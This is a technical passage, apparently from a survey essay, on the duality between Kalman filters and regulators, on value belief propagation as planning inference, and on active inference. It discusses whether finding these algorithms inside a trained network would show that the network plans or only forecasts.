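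Transposing reverses the direction of influence between variables. If speed affects position in the filter's model, position affects speed in the matching regulator's model. In one of Kalman and Bucy's examples, a signal passes through two components in series, and the matching control problem has them in the opposite order. A filter for one machine therefore generally matches a regulator for a different machine. With a single variable, transposing changes nothing, and Kalman and Bucy say of their simplest example that "the model is identical with its dual".

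### Finding the recursion in a network

Suppose a researcher finds a value in a trained network that goes from 1 to 1.5, 1.6 and 1.615, followed by a multiplication by 0.618. The researcher could conclude that the network uses a linear model and balances two quantities of equal size. Those quantities could be noise variances or costs, and the weights have no units that would show which.

Even with several variables, a researcher who knew the boat's true dynamics couldn't tell the filter from the regulator just by checking whether the network's recursion has $A$ or $A^\top$ in the relevant place. A trained network need not use an engineer's coordinates. *Two-Layer Linear Auto-Regressive Models Estimate Latent States* (2026) proves that certain small linear networks, trained only to predict, come to represent the Kalman filter's estimates, but only up to a similarity transformation, which is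 an invertible linear change of coordinates. Some change of this kind turns any square matrix into its transpose. The researcher would therefore have to trace the network's inputs and outputs to the receiver and the thruster.

Comparing the coefficients with facts about the boat would be more informative. In a well-trained filter, the ratio of the two quantities should match the measured sizes of the waves and the receiver's errors. In a regulator, it should match the relative penalties on drifting and using fuel. This comparison can't be made from the weights alone, and it can't distinguish a filter from a regulator if the two ratios are equal, as they are here.

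### Whether the direction of time settles it

One might argue that a backward recursion would be a sign of planning, since the filter works forward from the past and the regulator works backward from the end of the task.

Smoothing algorithms are a counterexample. Someone reconstructing the boat's track after the trip can use later readings to help locate the boat at earlier times. The Rauch–Tung–Striebel smoother, which Kim and Mehta discuss, runs a Kalman filter forward over the full record of readings, then works backward from the last estimate, correcting the earlier ones. With every coefficient set to 1, the filter's estimate has a variance of 0.618 after using the current reading, and smoothing lowers this to 0.447 on a long record.

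Another way to smooth is to compute backward messages, as in the weather model, and these follow the regulator's recursion exactly. The message to minute $t$ summarises the information about $x_t$ in the readings from that minute onwards. Its precision, which is one divided by its variance, is 1 when only the last reading is available. One minute earlier, that minute's own reading contributes 1 and the last reading contributes 0.5, because an extra wave has made it less informative. The total is 1.5, and the next two values are 1.6 and 1.615, the same numbers as in the regulator. An algorithm that only reconstructs the past can therefore run the same backward recursion as the regulator.

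In practice, the order in which a network calculates values need not match the order of events in the world. Both recursions compute 1.5 before 1.6, so the researcher needs other evidence of which minute each value refers to. A network that has stored the settled gain of 0.618 instead of computing it runs no recursion in either direction.

Finding a backward recursion still rules out a plain filter that updates on live readings. If the recursion also starts from a future time, it can't be smoothing recorded data, because nobody has observed the values clamped there. Those values could be suppositions, as when a forecaster works out what would probably precede some future event.

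### Todorov's general duality

Todorov argued in 2008 that Kalman's duality is correct but is an artefact of the linear case. If the boat's next state is a nonlinear function of its current state, there is no matrix to transpose, and he saw no sensible way to define the "dual" of such a function.

He also thought the dictionary paired the wrong quantities. If probabilities are exponentials of negative costs, a large cost coefficient, which makes the cost steep, should correspond to a sharply peaked probability with a small variance, but Kalman's dictionary matches it with a large variance.

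Todorov instead matched costs with precisions. His general relation is

$$r_t(x)\;\propto\;\exp(-v_t(x))$$

Here $v_t(x)$ is the lowest expected cost from state $x$ onwards, and $r_t(x)$ is the probability of all the readings from time $t$ onwards given that state. The smoother and the regulator had the same numbers because $r_t(x)$ is the backward message. In the boat example, a reading of zero every minute has the same effect as a target of zero.

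| Regulator | Kalman's match | Todorov's match |
|---|---|---|
| Cost coefficient | Variance of the prediction | Precision of the backward message |
| Cost of being off target | Variance of the disturbances | Precision of the readings |
| Cost of pushing | Variance of the reading errors | One divided by the variance of the disturbances |
| Dynamics | Transposed | Unchanged |
| Direction of time | Reversed | Unchanged |

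Todorov's version needs no transposes, so it also works for nonlinear systems. It does require a particular cost of control. In the discrete case, the controller chooses the probabilities of the next state directly. Its cost is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these and the passive probabilities $p(x'\mid x)$, which describe the system without control. If $q(x)$ is the cost of being in state $x$, the exponentiated value $z_t(x)=\exp(-v_t(x))$ then satisfies

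$$z_t(x)=e^{-q(x)}\sum_{x'}p(x'\mid x)\,z_{t+1}(x')$$

This is the recursion for a backward message, with $e^{-q(x)}$ as the likelihood of the reading. The best controller multiplies each passive probability by $z_{t+1}(x')$ and rescales. The controller can change these probabilities at that cost, unlike someone at the lever machine, so the calculation is not too optimistic here.

For the boat, this condition means that pushing must use little fuel if the waves are large and a lot if they are small. A thruster that uses fuel in any other way falls outside Todorov's class, although Kalman's duality still matches it with a filter. Todorov's estimation problems have no such restriction. The backward pass for any problem in this broad family also solves some control problem, which counts against the argument from a recognised algorithm.

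Kim and Mehta disagree with Todorov about why Kalman's duality is hard to extend. They accept that transposing has no meaning for nonlinear systems, but they think the main obstacle is reversing time when the system is random. In the linear case, the filter's weights on past readings are fixed in advance, so they can be computed backward. In a nonlinear model, the best weight on one reading can depend on earlier readings, but the recursion that determines the weights runs backward from the end.

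They solve this for hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes at random and produces readings. Their backward equation has a solution that depends at each moment only on the readings so far. In the linear case, it reduces to Kalman's duality. Kalman's duality therefore extends beyond the linear case, though not in the straightforward way that Todorov had ruled out.

*Dual Filter* (Chang and Mehta, 2025) uses this approach to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a sequence from a hidden Markov model. It treats the weights on earlier tokens as control inputs and the squared prediction error as the cost. The resulting algorithm closely parallels a transformer. Chang and Mehta ran it with 384 hidden states and sequences of 256 tokens. Someone who found this algorithm in a network could correctly call it optimal control, but it controls only the weight each earlier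 token gets in the prediction.

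## Value belief propagation, a message-passing algorithm that plans

Someone defending the argument from a recognised algorithm can point out that sum-product is not a very good planner. On the lever machine, it pulled each lever some of the time, although anyone who knows the odds should always pull the same one. If good planning needs a different algorithm from forecasting, researchers could look for the planning algorithm inside a network, and finding sum-product instead would be evidence that the network only predicts.

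In *What type of inference is planning?*, Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) proved that planning is a distinct type of inference, different from the standard types that most earlier work had used. They used this result to build a planner called value belief propagation, whose messages differ visibly from those of sum-product.

### One objective with different entropies

Suppose the lever machine's model includes the rewards but no prior on the levers. Each combination of lever and result then has a weight equal to the result's probability given the lever times the exponential of its reward. The weights are 0.135 for the sure lever with its middling result, 0.200 for the gamble with a good result, and 0.040 for the gamble with a bad result.

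Marginal inference, which sum-product performs, adds up all the weights to get 0.375 and computes each lever's share of that total. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) inference finds the single heaviest combination, which is to gamble and win. Marginal MAP inference adds up the weights over chance results and then picks the best sequence of actions, so it compares 0.240 for the gamble with 0.135 for the sure lever. Planning finds the best policy, in which later actions can depend on what has happened by then. The lever machine involves only one decision, so marginal MAP and planning give the same answer.

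All of these tasks amount to maximising an objective of the same form:

$$\max_q\;\Big(\mathbb{E}_q[\ln f(\tau)]+H^{\text{type}}(q)\Big)$$

Here $q$ is a probability distribution over histories $\tau$, and $f(\tau)$ is the product of all the tables in the factor graph. The first term, whose negative is called the energy, is largest when $q$ concentrates on histories where $f(\tau)$ is large. The second term is an entropy, which is larger when $q$ spreads out. All types of inference have the same energy term and differ only in the entropy term.

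| Type of inference | Entropy counted at each step | Maximum on the lever machine |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | $H(s_{t+1},a_t\mid s_t)$ | −0.98 |
| Planning | $H(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ | −1.43 |
| Marginal MAP | $H(s_{t+1},a_t\mid s_t)-H(a_t)$ | −1.43 |
| MAP | None | −1.61 |

Every type except MAP also counts uncertainty about the starting state.

The marginal entropy is the sum of the uncertainty about which action comes next and the uncertainty about which state follows that action. Planning inference counts only the uncertainty about the state, so $q$ does not score higher for leaving the choice of action open. In their proof, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues add the policy to the factor graph as an extra table and choose the policy that maximizes the objective. The best choice is $q$'s own action probabilities. The extra table then contributes minus the entropy of the policy, which cancels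 the action uncertainty in the marginal entropy.

*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* expresses the same change as a single correction to marginal inference, and *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) reuses it.

Theorem 1 of Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues gives the exact statement. Let $R(\tau)$ be the total reward of a history, let $P(\tau)$ be the product of its starting and transition probabilities, and let $\lambda$ be a positive number called the risk parameter. Then

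$$\max_\pi\frac1\lambda\ln\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[e^{\lambda R(\tau)}\right]=\max_q\frac1\lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_q\big[\ln P(\tau)+\lambda R(\tau)\big]+H^{\text{planning}}(q)\Big)$$

The left side is the best that any policy can achieve when success is measured by exponentiated reward. If the distribution $q$ maximises the right side, its conditional probabilities $q(a_t\mid s_t)$ are the best policy. The right side is concave, so a search for its maximum cannot get stuck on a lower peak.

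Comparing the entropies puts the maxima in a fixed order:

$$\text{MAP}\;\le\;\text{marginal MAP}\;\le\;\text{planning}\;\le\;\text{marginal}$$

A uniform prior over the two levers would lower the marginal value by $\ln 2$, to −1.67. With a uniform prior, the marginal value can never exceed the marginal MAP value. Of the standard types of inference, marginal MAP has the value that comes closest to the planning value from below, so Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues expect it to plan at least as well as the others. On a chain, exact planning takes one backward pass, but marginal MAP, which only approximates planning, is intractable to compute exactly in general.

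Liu and Ihler had already derived the same weighting for influence diagrams in *Belief Propagation for Structured Decision Making* (2012). Influence diagrams are probabilistic models with added nodes for decisions and utilities. Their formula starts with the entropy of the whole model and subtracts the entropy of each decision given what the decision-maker knows at the time. They describe marginal MAP as a "blind decision problem" because no decision can respond to anything observed along the way.

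The planning entropy treats action variables differently from all the others, so writing it down requires specifying which variables are actions. Marginal inference doesn't require this, which gives researchers a difference between the two computations to look for.

### The mountain race

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the difference comes down to one operation. Sum-product computes the backward message for a state by averaging over actions, and value belief propagation takes the maximum instead:

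$$\beta_t(s)=\max_a\beta_t(s,a)$$

The rest of the backward pass is unchanged, including the average over random outcomes. The backward messages are now the values from dynamic programming, which give the algorithm its name. A forward pass then gives the probability of reaching each state under the best policy.

*Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) illustrates the effect of this substitution with a runner who chooses between a fast trail over a ridge and a slow trail through a forest. Both trails fork later. On the ridge, one branch leads to certain success and the other ends in a chasm. In the forest, both branches reach the finish, with a 3/4 chance of success. The prior gives equal probability to the two options at every fork.

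| | Ridge | Forest | Chance of choosing the ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging over the later choice | 1/2 | 3/4 | 0.40 |
| Maximising over the later choice | 1 | 3/4 | 1 |

The average gives the ridge a value of 1/2 because it is calculated as if the runner chooses at random at the second fork. But a runner who follows the conditioned policy would always succeed from the ridge, because the posterior gives the branch to the chasm a probability of zero. This runner still chooses the forest 60% of the time. The policy succeeds 85% of the time overall, compared with 62.5% for random choices and 100% for the best policy.

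Karwowski and Douglas call this mismatch incoherence. Conditioning identifies actions that are likely to lead to success if later choices follow the prior, but a planner's later choices will follow its own policy. Taking the maximum accounts for this by assuming that later choices will be good.

This fault differs from optimism about luck. The mountain race has no randomness between the start and end of the trail, and the conditioned runner is too pessimistic about the ridge.

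### Returning to the gamble

On the lever machine, replacing the average with a maximum makes the planner gamble more often. With a risk parameter of 1, planning inference compares 0.240 for the gamble lever with 0.135 for the other and pulls the gamble lever every time, whereas sum-product pulls it 64% of the time. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* presents the entropy correction as an answer to optimistic inference, but here the correction alone makes the gambling worse.

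Lowering the risk parameter $\lambda$ fixes this. The value of the gamble is $\frac1\lambda\ln(0.2+0.8e^{-3\lambda})$, while the value of the sure lever is −2 for every $\lambda$.

| Risk parameter | Value of the gamble | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.43 | Gamble |
| 0.5 | −1.94 | Gamble |
| 0.3 | −2.15 | Sure lever |
| 0.1 | −2.32 | Sure lever |
| Approaching 0 | −2.40 | Sure lever |

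The choice switches at a $\lambda$ of about 0.45. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the gamble's value approaches its true average reward, and planning inference becomes ordinary maximisation of expected reward. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues show why by rewriting their objective as expected reward minus a penalty for overestimating the chance of a lucky outcome, where the penalty is divided by $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is tiny, the penalty for even slightly distorted beliefs about the machine is larger than any expected reward they could add.

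### How well it plans

Practical problems usually have many state variables, and thirty yes-or-no variables have about a billion joint states. Loopy belief propagation handles such models by passing messages about a few variables at a time, and value belief propagation does the same for planning. Most of its updates are the same as in loopy belief propagation, and it has the same convergence problems.

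Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues first tested value belief propagation on 5,000 small random problems, each with four time steps and a single all-or-nothing reward at the end. They ordered the problems by how random the results of actions were. Because the problems were small enough to solve exactly, the researchers could compare each type of inference with the best plan. In the most random problems, value belief propagation chose better actions than all the other types, even though it was approximate and some of the others were exact. In the nearly deterministic problems, exact MAP and exact marginal MAP did better.

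A second test shows why marginal MAP struggles with randomness. An agent has to finish at location 0, one of six locations, and it controls a knob that starts at 5. With the knob at 5, the agent can jump to any location, but which jump reaches the goal depends on where it is. With the knob at 0, any jump takes it to the goal. Turning the knob, or trying to move while at the goal, sends the agent to a random location other than the goal. The reward for finishing at the goal is 1 if the knob is still at 5 and 0.33 otherwise.

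Value belief propagation did not turn the knob. It waited until the last step, checked its location and jumped to the goal for a reward of 1. The marginal MAP planner spent its first five moves turning the knob down to 0 and received 0.33. That was sensible given its assumptions, because a final jump fixed in advance would reach the goal only one time in five, for an average reward of 0.2. The planner could revise its plan at every step, but its calculation could not represent this. A perfect MAP planner averaged about 0.13.

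The third test used six domains from a 2011 planning competition, including lifts, road traffic and computer networks, with ten problems in each. Wu and Khardon (2022), in *Approximate Inference for Stochastic Planning in Factored Spaces*, had set up this benchmark to compare two ways of planning with belief propagation. One treats success as observed and infers the actions, and the other searches for the action sequence with the highest estimated chance of success. Searching worked better. Wu and Khardon considered only action sequences fixed in advance, and noted that this setting covers most previous work on planning as inference.

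Value belief propagation was competitive with the best existing methods in the four of six domains where actions have almost certain results. In the other two, Game of Life and SysAdmin, which are more random, it clearly outperformed SOGBOFA-LC, a marginal MAP planner that had come second in the 2018 competition. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues rescaled the rewards to a range of 1 and set the risk parameter to 0.3, because the messages often failed to converge when it was zero. On the lever machine, where rewards have a range of 3, the equivalent setting is 0.1, which is low enough for the planner to choose the sure lever.

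The gap between the algorithms can also be small. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* compares ordinary belief propagation with value belief propagation on three grid games, running 1,000 episodes of each game. On a frozen lake with hidden holes, ordinary belief propagation reached the goal in 52% of episodes and value belief propagation in 55%, a difference within the margin of error. In a game about collecting rocks of unknown quality, both went straight to the exit every time. In Wumpus World, where the agent looks for gold among hidden pits, they succeeded in 1% and 6% of episodes, respectively.

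These results support the claim that planning inference is the best of these types of inference when actions have uncertain results, but they don't justify treating its absence as evidence that a network isn't planning. SOGBOFA-LC came second in a planning competition without it, and an agent using ordinary belief propagation crossed the frozen lake about half the time.

### Planning without a maximum

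Suppose, then, that researchers look inside a network for a maximum over actions and find only sums. The network could still be running a smoothed version of value belief propagation. To avoid numerical trouble when there are many variables, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues blend the planning entropy with the marginal entropy. A number $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1 sets the proportions, and in an ordinary Markov decision process the backward message becomes

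$$\beta_t(s)=\Big(\sum_a\beta_t(s,a)^{1/\varepsilon}\Big)^{\varepsilon}$$

At $\varepsilon=1$ this is a plain sum, and as $\varepsilon$ approaches 0 it becomes the maximum. In the mountain race, the policy changes gradually between these extremes.

| $\varepsilon$ | Chance of choosing the ridge |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 0.33 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 |
| Approaching 0 | 1 |

The ridge becomes the more likely choice when $\varepsilon$ falls below about 0.42, but that threshold depends on the numbers in this race. No value of $\varepsilon$ separates forecasting from planning. In their experiments, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues start each run at $\varepsilon=1$ and lower it as the messages settle, so the program begins as ordinary belief propagation and becomes a planner during the run. Liu and Ihler had used a similar parameter for influence diagrams.

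Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues also prove that this smoothing is the same as maximum entropy reinforcement learning, with $\varepsilon=\alpha\lambda$, where $\alpha$ is the size of the entropy bonus. The following table gives the chance of pulling the gamble lever under each policy so far for the lever machine.

| | Entropy bonus of 1 | No entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Risk parameter of 1 | 0.64 (exact conditioning on success) | 1 (planning inference) |
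| Risk parameter approaching 0 | 0.40 (Levine's correction) | 0 (highest expected reward) |

The engineer who heard the alarm also got 0.64, so this table lists an ordinary posterior as the policy of a planner that favors risk and variety. A researcher who found sum-product in a network would have found one setting of a planning algorithm.

A planner can also reach the maximum by repeating ordinary inference. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* derives a version of value belief propagation that uses only sum-product messages. After each round, the algorithm multiplies its current beliefs about the actions into the table for the next state, then passes the messages again. Promising actions gain weight each round until one has nearly all of it. The same happens in the mountain race if each posterior becomes the next prior. Two rounds raise the chance of choosing the ridge to 0.47,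 and ten raise it to 0.90, as in the smoothed version. Karwowski and Douglas prove that such repetition converges to an optimal policy if the original prior gave every action some chance.

Liu and Ihler found a similar procedure for influence diagrams. Every step is a standard marginal inference problem that existing software can solve, so someone who examined a single step would see only marginal inference.

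The maximization over actions can also happen outside the model. *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams* (2013) shows how to solve decision problems with ordinary inference algorithms, both exact and approximate. ARollout, one of the planners in the 2011 competition tests, runs a forward pass of belief propagation for each possible next action and then chooses the action with the highest score. That comparison takes one line of code, which a scaffold could run while a network did the forward passes. The network would then contain no maximum over actions, and each of its outputs would be an accurate forecast.

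### A maximum without planning

Finding a maximum is also weaker evidence of planning than it seems. Suppose a journalist learns that a runner who chose at random at every fork succeeded in the mountain race, and wants to know how. The runner's most likely first trail is the forest, with a probability of 0.6. But the most likely complete route is the ridge followed by the safe branch, at 0.4, because the two forest routes have probabilities of 0.3 each.

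MAP inference finds the most probable complete route, using messages that take a maximum over actions. The journalist therefore does the same calculation as a planner and picks the same route, even though the race is over. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues prove that MAP, marginal MAP and planning inference all have the same optimal solution whenever actions are deterministic and the starting state is known.

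The pattern is more distinctive when results are uncertain. Planning averages over chance results and maximises over actions, whereas MAP inference maximises over both. A planner with several decisions to make has to alternate between averaging and maximising, in the order in which it will learn things. Liu and Ihler call this the sum-max-sum rule. Someone reconstructing the past with marginal or MAP inference has no reason to alternate in this way, so finding the pattern in a network would be good evidence that the network computes a best policy for something.

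Finding this algorithm in a network would not show that the network wants the outcome, or that the actions are its own. A safety analyst might want to know the highest probability of an accident at a chemical plant under any behaviour by its operators. The analyst would clamp the outcome to "accident", average over equipment failures and take the maximum over the operators' actions at each step. A saboteur who wanted to cause an accident would do the same calculation, but would then carry out the actions instead of reporting the probability.

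## The active inference agent

The planners described so far start from rewards and turn them into probabilities. Active inference, a theory of perception and action developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues, doesn't use rewards. An active inference agent has beliefs about the state of the world and about what its actions will do. Its goals are also beliefs, which assign probabilities to what it will observe.

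The usual example is a T-shaped maze with a reward in either the left or the right arm. *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* (van de Laar, Koudahl and colleagues, 2022) simulates a version in which the agent starts in the middle, assigns equal probability to the two arms and has two moves. A cue at the bottom of the maze shows which arm is correct. Once the agent enters an arm, it cannot leave. The correct arm gives a reward 90% of the time and the wrong one 10%. According to *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024), people who face this kind of choice most often look at the cue first.

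### Variational free energy

Variational free energy scores a set of beliefs $q(s)$ about the state of the world, given a model $p$ and an observation $o$:

$$F[q]=\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log q(s)-\log p(o,s)\big]=D\big[q(s)\,\|\,p(s\mid o)\big]-\log p(o)$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and base-2 logarithms give the result in bits. The divergence is zero only when the beliefs $q$ match the posterior, so an agent that minimises $F$ is doing Bayesian inference, or approximating it if $q$ must come from a restricted family. The remaining term, $-\log p(o)$, is the surprise, which is large when the observation is improbable under the model.

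Suppose the agent skips the cue, enters the left arm and finds the reward. Its free energy is 1.74 bits if it still considers the arms equally likely to be correct, and 1.15 bits if it becomes certain that left was correct. The true posterior, 90% for left, gives the minimum of 1 bit. This equals the surprise of finding the reward, which had a probability of one half.

According to the free energy principle, the broader theory behind active inference, living things perceive and act to minimise variational free energy. The formula is easy to apply to perception, because there is an observation to put into it, but harder to apply to planning, because the observations have not happened yet.

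### Preferences as priors, and expected free energy

Active inference agents plan with a second distribution over observations, the goal prior $\tilde p(o)$, which gives high probability to the observations the agent prefers. For the second move in the maze, van de Laar and colleagues give finding the reward a weight of $e^2$, missing it a weight of $e^{-2}$ and every other observation a weight of 1. Rescaled to sum to 1, these weights give finding the reward a probability of 0.78 and missing it a probability of 0.014. The goal prior for the first move is flat.

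The agent also has ordinary predictions. Its model says, for instance, that it has no chance of finding a reward at the cue. Expected free energy compares the predictions for each move $a$ with the goal prior:

$$G(a)=\underbrace{D\big[q(o\mid a)\,\|\,\tilde p(o)\big]}_{\text{risk}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(s\mid a)}\big[H(o\mid s)\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}-\text{novelty}$$

Risk is the distance between the observations the agent predicts and those it prefers. Ambiguity is how uncertain the observation would be even if the agent knew the state. Novelty is how much the agent expects to learn about the fixed parameters of its model, such as how reliable the cue is. The maze agent already knows these, so its novelty is zero. Some papers define risk over states instead of observations. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues, 2025) points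 out that this gives a different cost function that reflects the same concerns.

A plan's score is the sum of the scores of its moves. For the maze, the formulas give the following scores in bits, where lower is better.

| Plan | Ambiguity | Risk | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the cue and stay there | 0 | 7.25 | 7.25 |
| Go to the cue, then to either arm | 0.47 | 7.25 | 7.72 |
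| Go straight to either arm | 0.94 | 7.25 | 8.19 |
| Go to the cue, then back to the start | 1 | 7.25 | 8.25 |
| Wait, then go to the cue | 1 | 7.25 | 8.25 |
| Wait, then go to either arm | 1.47 | 7.25 | 8.72 |
| Wait at the start | 2 | 7.25 | 9.25 |

Risk is the same for every plan, because until the agent has seen the cue, each arm is as likely to be wrong as right and the agent's preferences cancel out. Its choice therefore depends on ambiguity. The cue is unambiguous because it always points to the correct arm. At the start, the agent sees a random left-or-right signal, which adds one bit of ambiguity per move.

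The best plan is to go to the cue and stay there, which would never collect the reward. But the agent carries out only the first move before planning again. If the cue points right, the agent's belief that the reward is in the right arm rises from 50% to 100%. The scores for the next move are then 2.94 for the right arm, 5.25 for staying or returning to the start, and 7.56 for the left arm. The preferences now affect the choice, and the agent goes right. Many active inference agents instead choose at random with exponentiated scores as weights, and such an agent would go right 69% of the time.

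The odd first plan comes from a shortcut in the calculation. The calculation predicts the second move from the agent's current beliefs, as though the agent would learn nothing from looking at the cue, so it counts the same bit of information twice. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) removes the shortcut by working out what the agent would believe after each possible observation, and tests the result on a simulated rat whose cue is right 95% of the time. De Vries and colleagues note that this requires a search tree that grows combinatorially with the length of the plan.

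Multiplying the goal prior into the model and running ordinary inference doesn't produce this behaviour. The twelve of the sixteen possible plans that end in an arm then tie for best, whether or not the agent sees the cue first. Van de Laar and colleagues found the same lack of preference in their simulations. Their own remedy requires each predicted observation to take a definite value, and an agent using it planned from the beginning to visit the cue and then an arm.

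### Curiosity and reward

In this maze, an agent doesn't need a special drive for information to visit the cue. Suppose an agent seeks only reward, scoring 2 if it finds it and −2 if it doesn't, and its second move can depend on what it has seen. On average, going to the cue and then to the indicated arm scores $0.9\times2-0.1\times2=1.6$, while entering an arm without seeing the cue scores 0. This agent visits the cue too, because the information helps it find the reward.

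Van de Laar and colleagues ran a better test in which both arms pay out 50% of the time, so learning from the cue which arm is "correct" doesn't increase the expected reward. A reward maximiser has no reason to visit the cue, but the agent that minimised expected free energy still preferred it. When the correct arm instead always pays, entering an arm reveals as much as the cue does, and the agent sometimes goes straight into the wrong arm and gets stuck.

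Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Active inference and artificial reasoning* that information-seeking actions cannot come from maximising a value function of states. This is right if "states" means states of the world, but a planner can also assign values to its own belief states, as in the fog-bound robot's case. The figure of 1.6 above is one such value.

### Where each framework puts value

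Active inference and control as inference both encode goals as probabilities. In *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) wrote both frameworks in the same notation and found that they put value in different parts of the model.

| | Control as inference | Active inference |
|---|---|---|
| Where value goes | Likelihood of an added optimality variable | Prior over observations |
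| Model of the world | Separate from the goals | Biased towards preferred observations |
| Exploration | Random, from the entropy of actions | Directed, from expected information gain |

The last row follows from the first. With value in the prior, risk and ambiguity together can be rearranged as

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\tilde p(o)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[D[q(s\mid o)\,\|\,q(s)]\big]$$

where everything depends on the chosen action. The second expectation is the information the agent expects to gain about the state. Millidge and colleagues also tried moving the preferences from the prior into the likelihood. The information gain disappeared, and the objective became the one that control as inference uses when the agent can see the state directly.

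When the state is hidden, control as inference has its own ambiguity term, which Millidge and colleagues say active inference lacks in that form. But ambiguity is a poor substitute for information gain. If the maze also had a blank wall that looked the same wherever the reward was, looking at it would have zero ambiguity, like looking at the cue, but the agent would learn nothing from it. On the first move, expected free energy is 4 bits for the wall and 3 for the cue, because the risk term favours varied observations when the goal prior is flat.

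These two objectives do lead to different exploration, but the difference doesn't apply to planning as inference in general. O'Donoghue and Tarbouriech, with their colleagues, proposed alternatives to control as inference that also direct their exploration, using uncertainty about values.

### Is expected free energy an inference objective?

Active inference is attractive because a single principle, minimising variational free energy, is supposed to cover perception, learning and action. Expected free energy doesn't fit this principle well. Van de Laar and colleagues point out that it doesn't have the form of a variational free energy, because it averages over observations and states but includes only the beliefs about states in the numerator inside its logarithm. It also contains a posterior, which inference is supposed to find. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message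 Passing* argues more generally that expected free energy is not a free energy for any fixed model, because the agent's own beliefs appear inside the logarithm.

If that were all, curiosity would be something researchers had added to the inference by hand. Some researchers have proposed other objectives, including one by Millidge and colleagues that subtracts the ambiguity term. *Active inference* (2019) mentions this objective but keeps the ambiguity term because the paper is about curious agents.

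De Vries and colleagues tried to restore the unity by giving the model "epistemic priors", which favour actions that keep many states reachable, states that produce predictable observations, and observations that reveal something about the model's parameters. They prove that the variational free energy of the enlarged model equals the average expected free energy of the plans plus a penalty for complexity.

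These priors depend on the posterior, whereas a prior would normally be available before inference starts. In *A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2025) handled this by alternating between computing the posterior and using it to update the epistemic priors. They acknowledge that the process may not converge.

*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* removes the priors altogether. Its Theorem 1 shows that they have exactly the same effect as a few entropy terms in the objective. With $\theta$ for the unknown parameters and $a_t$ for the action that leads from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, the free energy of the enlarged model is

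$$F[q]+\sum_t\Big(2H(o_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1},\theta)-H(o_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1})-H(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

Here $F[q]$ is the free energy of the original model with preferences included. One copy of $H(o_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1},\theta)$ penalises ambiguity. The other copy, together with $-H(o_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1})$, rewards novelty, because the difference between the two entropies is how much an observation would reveal about $\theta$. The last term rewards keeping more than one next state possible, so the agent tries to match a preferred distribution over states rather than simply pursue preferred states.

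This is still marginal inference, with an added incentive to seek information. To turn it into planning, the paper adds the conditional entropy $H(a_t\mid s_t)$ for each step, the same correction that distinguishes value belief propagation from sum-product. The resulting algorithm passes messages of the usual form through modified tables, which it updates as it runs.

This answers the objection in a practical sense, because one objective now covers goals and curiosity, and message passing can minimise it. But the entropy terms are not evidence about anything, and Bayes' rule does not supply them. The paper describes the choice of entropy correction as separate from the choice of model, and attributes everything specific to active inference to that correction. Minimising expected free energy is inference in the same broad sense as planning was in the previous section, where changing the entropy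 changed the question. The practical gain is also limited, because some corrections have opposite signs. The usual convergence guarantees for belief propagation therefore no longer apply, and the size of the updates had to be tuned for each environment.

### Three grid worlds and two mazes

The same paper tested the corrections in the three grid games from the previous section. In each game, some information is hidden from the agent, but it can act to find out more. On the frozen lake, a scan takes one step and makes all later readings nearly certain. In the rock game, the agent can check one rock at a time, and the results are more accurate at close range. In Wumpus World, a scan makes the signs of nearby hazards clearer for a single step.

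| Planner | Frozen lake, success | Rocks, average reward | Wumpus World, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary belief propagation | 52% | 1.00 | 1% |
| Value belief propagation | 55% | 1.00 | 6% |
| With the next-state entropy term added | 50% | 1.00 | 24% |
| Alternating epistemic priors, no novelty | 96% | 1.00 | 5% |
| All corrections | 96% | 4.01 | 41% |

The alternating planner did as well as the full one in the lake game, where scanning makes the rest of the game less ambiguous. It failed in the other two games, where a reading helps only by revealing something about the hidden layout. The alternating planner leaves out this benefit, which is called novelty. In the rock game, the full planner collected 98.7% of the good rocks and earned about the same average reward as an agent that knew every rock's quality would.

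Curiosity is less necessary in the rock game than the results suggest. Taking a good rock gives a reward of 2, and taking a bad one gives −3. Half the rocks are good, so taking an unchecked rock loses 0.5 on average. The planners without the novelty term went straight to the exit, for a reward of 1. But a check made while standing on a rock is always right, so checking the rock and taking it only if it is good would gain 1 on average. A planner that maximizes only reward would find this strategy if its later actions could depend on the result of the check. The policies in these experiments depend only on the agent's current state, which in this game is its position, and part of the novelty term's effect is to make up for that restriction.

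The comparison also provides little evidence about the planning correction, because the only planner without it, ordinary belief propagation, lacks the other corrections too. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference* has a more useful comparison, in a maze where the agent had to learn what its observations meant. A short route to the goal led through fog, and a longer one let the agent tell exactly where it was. Over 100 episodes, a planner with preferences alone reached the goal 47 times on average. Adding the planning correction raised this to 81, and adding the epistemic corrections raised it to 96.

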